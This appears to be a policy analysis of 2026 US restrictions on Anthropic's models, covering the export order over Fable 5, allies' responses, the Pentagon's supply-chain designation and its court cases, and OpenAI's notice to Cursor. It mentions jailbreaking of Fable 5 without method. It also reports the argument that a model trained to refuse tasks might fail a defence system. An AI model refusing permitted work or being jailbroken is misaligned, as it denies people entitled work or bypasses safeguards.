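The Japanese AI company Sakana used the order to market its Fugu Ultra model, which it advertised as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Graylin and Rosenwasser report. Such a model could reduce the risk of an American company withdrawing access, but Japan's AI programmes still depend on global supply chains, including those for chips.

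### The request for an exemption

Macron agreed that authoritarian governments should not get the most advanced models. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes a friendly lunch at which G7 leaders and AI executives united around keeping China at bay. The allies therefore wanted Washington to include them and exclude China, rather than set equal terms for all users.

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An unnamed American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). The official had a point, because a British user could jailbreak Fable 5 as easily as a Brazilian one, but the order let Americans keep their access even though they could jailbreak it just as easily.

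Accounts conflict on what happened next. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the order at the summit, but Macron told reporters he had made a forceful plea for access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access about a day after the reported refusal.

Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*, relaying Bloomberg, describes how an alternative to Trump's block on AI models might work. Governments and national cybersecurity agencies would vet organisations seeking access, and cyber-defence bodies might also check how they used the models. Allies would thus share in the vetting, which Washington and the AI companies had done for Project Glasswing. The summit produced no firm agreement.

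### Complaints about rank and complaints about reliability

The AI Diffusion Rule had already angered allies in January 2025 by placing some of them in its middle group. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that it restricted some EU members but not others. They argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

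Those governments complained mainly about their rank. Under the rule, they at least knew how many chips they could buy and how to get more. In June 2026 the restriction applied equally to all foreigners, but nobody knew how long it would last or what an ally could do to end it. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, says chip controls usually set out restrictions in advance, which lets businesses plan their contracts around them.

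The order also contradicted what Washington had been telling its partners. According to Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had promoted American AI exports at a meeting of Asia-Pacific governments by promising them "the AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization" they wanted. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) think improvised access decisions have weakened this pitch.

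BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to its chip controls in November 2026. Their position is closer to the middle group's, because they know what BIS will consider when it reviews licences. They also have a particular reason to resent the controls, because BIS treats them as likely routes to China while exempting American-owned buyers in the same cities.

It is too early to tell whether these countries will tighten their own controls, as BIS wants, or buy from other suppliers. Two of them had already begun using Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published on 14 June.

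### What allies did

Politicians can easily make angry statements, so changes in budgets and contracts are better evidence that allies have lost confidence in American suppliers. However, most of the known spending began before the order.

| Response | Size | Link to the June order |
|---|---|---|
| EU InvestAI programme | Aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | None, because the EU announced it in 2025 |
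| EU technology sovereignty package | Proposals on cloud computing, AI and open-source software | None, because it came out earlier in June |
| British Sovereign AI Unit's investment phase | £500 million | None, because it began in April 2026 |
| British national supercomputer | £750 million, planned for 2030 | Unlikely, given the time needed to plan it |
| More French funding for AI | Promised by Macron, with no amount reported | Strong, because he offered it as insurance against a breakdown in cooperation |
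| Rio de Janeiro's open model | One model | At most its timing, since it came out two days after the order |

A British consortium that includes the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI says the June cut-off fuelled this push for sovereignty. But the consortium announced its plan around the same time as the order, so the order probably didn't cause it.

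There is little evidence that customers have switched suppliers. CEPA says that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites several reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. Neither claim includes a figure for contracts cancelled or moved. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, proposed redirecting public procurement to French and European suppliers, but he did not have the authority to order it.

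The shutdown itself did little damage. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that probably no European company had yet built its whole business on models that had just become available. An interruption of less than three weeks is also too short to explain programmes that take years to prepare. Its effects would show up later, in 2027 budgets and customers' decisions on renewing contracts.

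Spending more doesn't necessarily bring independence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Isambard-AI, Britain's leading AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Mistral was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

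### Why using a chokepoint encourages exit

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a country can gain power from networks that others rely on. Some of these networks, such as the messaging system banks use for international payments, depend on a few central hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

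Frontier AI gives the United States similar power because a few American companies run the most capable hosted models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. They say the literature predicts that coercion will encourage its targets to leave the network, and that repeated coercion will make them leave faster. The panopticon effect gives foreign governments another reason to leave, since they may not want an American provider to handle sensitive requests.

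Suppose a foreign ministry depends on an American model. A cut-off would cost it $40 million without a fallback and $10 million with one, so the fallback would save $30 million. If the fallback costs $3 million a year, it is worth having when the annual chance of a cut-off is above 10%.

Before June, the ministry might have put that chance at 2% and gone without a fallback. If the order raises the ministry's estimate to 15%, the ministry will pay for one, even if the June shutdown caused it no losses. A brief interruption could therefore have lasting effects.

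A later American promise might reduce the estimated chance of a cut-off to 8%. An estimate that low would have stopped the ministry from building a fallback, but it may not persuade the ministry to abandon one it has already built. The existing system might cost only $1 million a year to run, in which case abandoning it would save money only if the chance of a cut-off fell below about 3%.

Restricting allies as well as China can drive away more customers than restricting China alone. The Chinese government already blocks American AI services and promotes Chinese alternatives, so the United States has fewer customers to lose there. Allies might have stayed without the restriction, and each one that leaves reduces American sales and future influence.

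### The Galileo precedent

Satellite navigation is a good test of the argument because the main threat to allies was that the United States might deny them service. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

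The GPS precedent suggests that friendly assurances don't always stop allies from building their own systems. Europe went ahead with Galileo after the United States had restored the full civilian GPS signal, and Galileo began its first services in 2016. But Europe also wanted work for its space industry, so fear of being denied access was not its only reason.

Copying this with frontier AI would be harder, because a frontier model may fall behind within months. A navigation satellite can work for more than a decade, and an older one still provides a useful position fix.

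The cost of staying at the frontier also keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that continued, a country that spent $500 million on a training run this year would need about $2.9 billion to hold a comparable position two years later (500 × 2.4²). Europe could maintain Galileo once it was complete, but it would have to keep building new frontier models.

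However, older models get cheaper to reproduce. Woodward and Rogoyski say a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026. Customers can also download an open-weight model now, whereas Europe had to wait years for its satellites. The chokepoint argument therefore implies that allies will acquire cheaper fallbacks long before they match American developers. The fallbacks may still take business from those developers, because many customers don't need the best model.

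### The case for including allies

Supporters of broad controls can reply that a restricted model could reach China through an allied country. MacCarthy writes in Tech Policy Press that American controls stemmed partly from suspicion that Chinese entities could gain access to advanced models and use them against critical infrastructure. CEPA mentions reports that China had already gained access to Mythos. Officials had also worried about the South Korean telecommunications company in Project Glasswing.

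This is a good reason to check organisations in allied countries, but it doesn't justify excluding all of them. Washington could exempt British-owned companies in London while still excluding Chinese-owned ones there. It could also ask the British government to help with the checks, as the G7 proposal suggested. Such an exemption would still have required Anthropic to sort its customers quickly, which it said it couldn't do in June.

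Speed is a better argument for starting with a broad restriction. If officials believe an attack is close, they can stop access first and add exemptions once they have checked who is safe. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) also argues that American restrictions on frontier AI would have come eventually, so allies may have learned of their dependence with fairly little harm.

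Washington added exemptions after 14 days, but its letter of 26 June covered approved American institutions and Anthropic's own foreign staff, not allied governments. Allies that expected special treatment therefore had little evidence that they would be next. Officials could have avoided part of this problem by agreeing a list of trusted foreign organisations before an emergency, when they had time to vet them.

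Including allies in the restrictions may also make it harder to restrict China. CEPA notes that American controls on chipmaking equipment depend on the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of it. Their governments were already angry about a bill in Congress to extend American restrictions on their lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. An ally that loses access to American models has less reason to give up its own sales to China.

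### Guarantees and fallbacks

European researchers disagree about whether to build alternatives or bargain for access. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

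Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allied governments seek standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks its commitments. They suggest that countries use their own strengths in the negotiations, such as the Dutch company ASML's dominance in lithography.

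The United Arab Emirates obtained a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had identified using chip exports as leverage in wider negotiations as one option for Washington after the AI Diffusion Rule. A country that accepts such terms may gain a more dependable supply but lose some freedom in its foreign policy.

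Leverage makes a guarantee more believable because breaking it would harm the United States. If Washington expected the Netherlands to respond to another shutdown by withholding lithography machines, it would have more reason to consult the Dutch first. But carrying out that threat would hurt Dutch industry and encourage others to find a substitute for ASML. Small countries with nothing comparable to withhold would need to bargain as a group.

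Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to prepare for broken guarantees. They recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, and an open-weight model as a fallback. Buying the same model through several cloud companies doesn't help. In June, customers lost access to Anthropic's models on all the major platforms at once because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

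The fallback should include model weights stored in the country, enough chips to run them, and regular tests of switching over. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for running models for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many countries that could never train a frontier model could afford that. The fallback would be good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, but less useful against attackers with better models.

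Open-weight models also carry risks. Users can remove their safeguards, Chinese developers might stop publishing the best ones, and the US government might restrict them. In July 2026, after reports that the government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies urged it to keep them available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. A country that stores a copy of a model can keep using it after losing access to the download site, but it isn't guaranteed access to the next version.

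The United States has adopted part of this approach for itself. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

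## What singling out one company signals

A measure against one company is the easiest kind to write narrowly, because it can name the target without anyone having to check passports or trace owners. But it also affects that company's users and shows competitors that the same could happen to them. The target may be a supplier whose products a government bans or a customer that an AI developer stops serving.

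### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February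 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems if someone might tamper with those products. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, and three main measures followed.

| Measure | What it barred | Legal position in late November 2026 |
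|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive of 27 February | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's directive of 27 February | Defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work | Unlawful, according to the same court |
| Hegseth's designation of 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | The Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work | In force |

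The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after the two February directives. It relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could reach Claude through a back door once the Pentagon had installed it. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to the California court, that left only "trust" as a justification. Officials said they couldn't trust Anthropic because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI.

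The surviving ban applies to products that contractors use "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the question of whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or software that a contractor's military and civilian teams share. Because this is unclear, some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely, much as Anthropic shut off its own models for everyone in June.

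### Two courts, two accounts of the motive

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under a second procurement law, section 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the California court ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract doesn't fit this definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Just before declaring Anthropic a threat to national security, Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to it, and Pentagon officials kept negotiating a contract with the company afterwards.

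The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. FASCSA covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the judges' worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

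On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds because one judge dissented and the California court had ruled the other way. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, contractors must obey the FASCSA ban even though Anthropic won in California.

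### The warning to other suppliers

The California court's account of the motive suggests that competitors should avoid criticising the government in public, while the D.C. Circuit's suggests that they should avoid refusing the Pentagon's terms. On either account, a company that ignores that lesson can lose much more than its contract.

Suppose another developer has similar limits on military use and would give up as much as $300 million to keep them. Refusing the Pentagon's terms would normally cost it a $200 million contract, so it would refuse. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, it thinks refusing also brings a 10% chance of a ban that would cost it $2 billion in other business. The expected cost of refusing is now $400 million (200 + 0.1 × 2,000), so it accepts the terms. The government has changed this developer's behaviour without restricting it, and outsiders may never find out.

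The invented $2 billion figure is plausible. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The damage may have been smaller, since the court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the ban.

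People in the industry noticed the warning. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". None of this shows that a competitor has changed its terms.

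The government's supporters can reply that a military shouldn't depend on a supplier who might refuse a task during a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Allied governments have much the same fear about American AI. This risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of its contractors' weapons software. But it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

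The argument also applies to many ordinary suppliers. National Law Review notes that a software company can usually push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and that under the D.C. Circuit's reading, either power might make the company a supply-chain risk. A law that could cover so many companies leaves officials to choose which to designate.

### Why only Anthropic received an order in June

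Selective enforcement was also the main complaint about the June export order. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Froman lists three competing explanations for the order: the jailbreak, the South Korean company's access to Mythos, and the administration's continuing quarrel with Anthropic.

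Some evidence supports the government's explanation that Fable 5 had a specific flaw and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, whereas officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company could have kept them longer. Sending a letter to one company is also normal practice for BIS. Mondaq notes that Nvidia received such letters about its exports to China as recently as 2025.

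Critics saw the order as punishment, a concern the Stimson Center calls understandable. The quotation that best supports their view comes from Hegseth, who celebrated the order by writing that the Pentagon had "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

Hegseth's comment shows that a senior official was pleased with the order, but the Commerce Department issued it, and he may have used it to defend his own decision. Anthropic's replication tests are better evidence for the critics. If at least eight models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, the flaw alone doesn't explain why officials acted against only one developer, especially since Amazon's chief executive had also warned them about other companies' models.

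The closest comparison is OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which the administration also asked to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 later that month. But OpenAI received a request about an unreleased model, while Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, about one already on sale. The difference might reflect hostility to Anthropic, or that OpenAI agreed to delay and Anthropic refused to withdraw. It would be easier to tell which if another developer had refused a similar request.

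On the public evidence, officials probably had a real safety concern. The earlier dispute may have made them quicker to distrust Anthropic's assurances and to use their most forceful tool.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

An AI company can also single out a customer. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers, including OpenAI. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of the company that makes Cursor. SpaceX had already absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, so OpenAI was now supplying models to a competitor's tool.

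Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed ending Cursor's access on 12 November and said OpenAI would not provide future models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra.

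Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, a sign of how easily a competitor can fill the gap when one provider withdraws.

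The developers who used Cursor had broken no terms, and OpenAI acknowledged that they would be the most affected. They could still connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay OpenAI directly, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not work with autocomplete, background agents and several other features. This workaround suggests that OpenAI objected to SpaceX as a go-between and had no complaint about the developers.

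The cut-off never happened, because OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on how others could use its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies. If those protections work, a better contract and better monitoring could address OpenAI's concern. But the threat of a cut-off may also have helped OpenAI negotiate, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

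Anthropic had made a similar decision in June 2025. After reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained its access in July after Cognition bought it.

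OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice after a completed sale and cited broken contracts, whereas Anthropic acted on an expected sale and cited mainly commercial reasons. Anthropic later supported Cursor under SpaceX's ownership, which suggests that it doesn't object to every customer owned by a competing developer. Either way, a start-up that depends on one developer's models now has to consider how that developer would react to a buyer.

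### Telling a safety measure from a penalty

Published criteria and a stated way to comply help outsiders tell whether a restriction is a safety measure or a penalty, just as they help a rival country judge an exclusion. When the restriction targets a single company, outsiders can also check whether similar models or customers get the same treatment.

| Measure | Published criteria | Equal treatment of similar cases | A stated way to comply |
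|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | A statute, which the D.C. Circuit read very broadly | Poor, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models | Accept "all lawful uses" |
| June export order | None for how dangerous a model must be | Doubtful, since comparable models stayed on sale | Apply for a licence, with no published standard for getting one |
| OpenAI's notice to Cursor | Public terms of service and a private contract clause | Unknown | None in the notice, though the companies later agreed on protections |
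| Anthropic's withdrawal from Windsurf | None | Unclear, given its later support for Cursor | None announced |

The Pentagon's demand shows that a clear way to comply isn't enough to distinguish a safeguard from a penalty, because a threat also makes clear what the target must do. Complying should also remove the danger that supposedly justified the measure, and accepting the Pentagon's terms would have removed only part of it. Claude might have refused fewer military tasks, but Anthropic would still have trained the model and supplied its updates, so it could have manipulated Claude as easily as before. The designation therefore looks more like a penalty than the June order does. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic looks most like one, because it went far beyond the systems at risk.

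Urgency may excuse the June order's lack of criteria, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving comparable models alone over the following 18 days, when officials could have tested each of them with Amazon's technique. The review process in the June executive order might eventually provide a common standard, but the government had not published its procedures or definitions when Mondaq's lawyers wrote about it that summer.

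Private companies don't owe their customers the same explanations. A developer may cut off a competitor for ordinary commercial reasons, not for safety or as a penalty. Windsurf's case fits that description best. The tests matter more when a company claims to be acting for safety, as OpenAI partly did when it mentioned Astra. OpenAI could support that claim by publishing the protections it now requires of SpaceX and requiring them of other large customers that train their own models.

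A measure against a single company can still pass all three tests. Suppose a government publishes a standard for resistance to jailbreaks and checks five comparable models against it. If three fail and the government restricts only one, that model's developer has good reason to suspect a grudge. If only one fails, the government can restrict that model alone, and the other four developers learn what they must do to avoid the same treatment.
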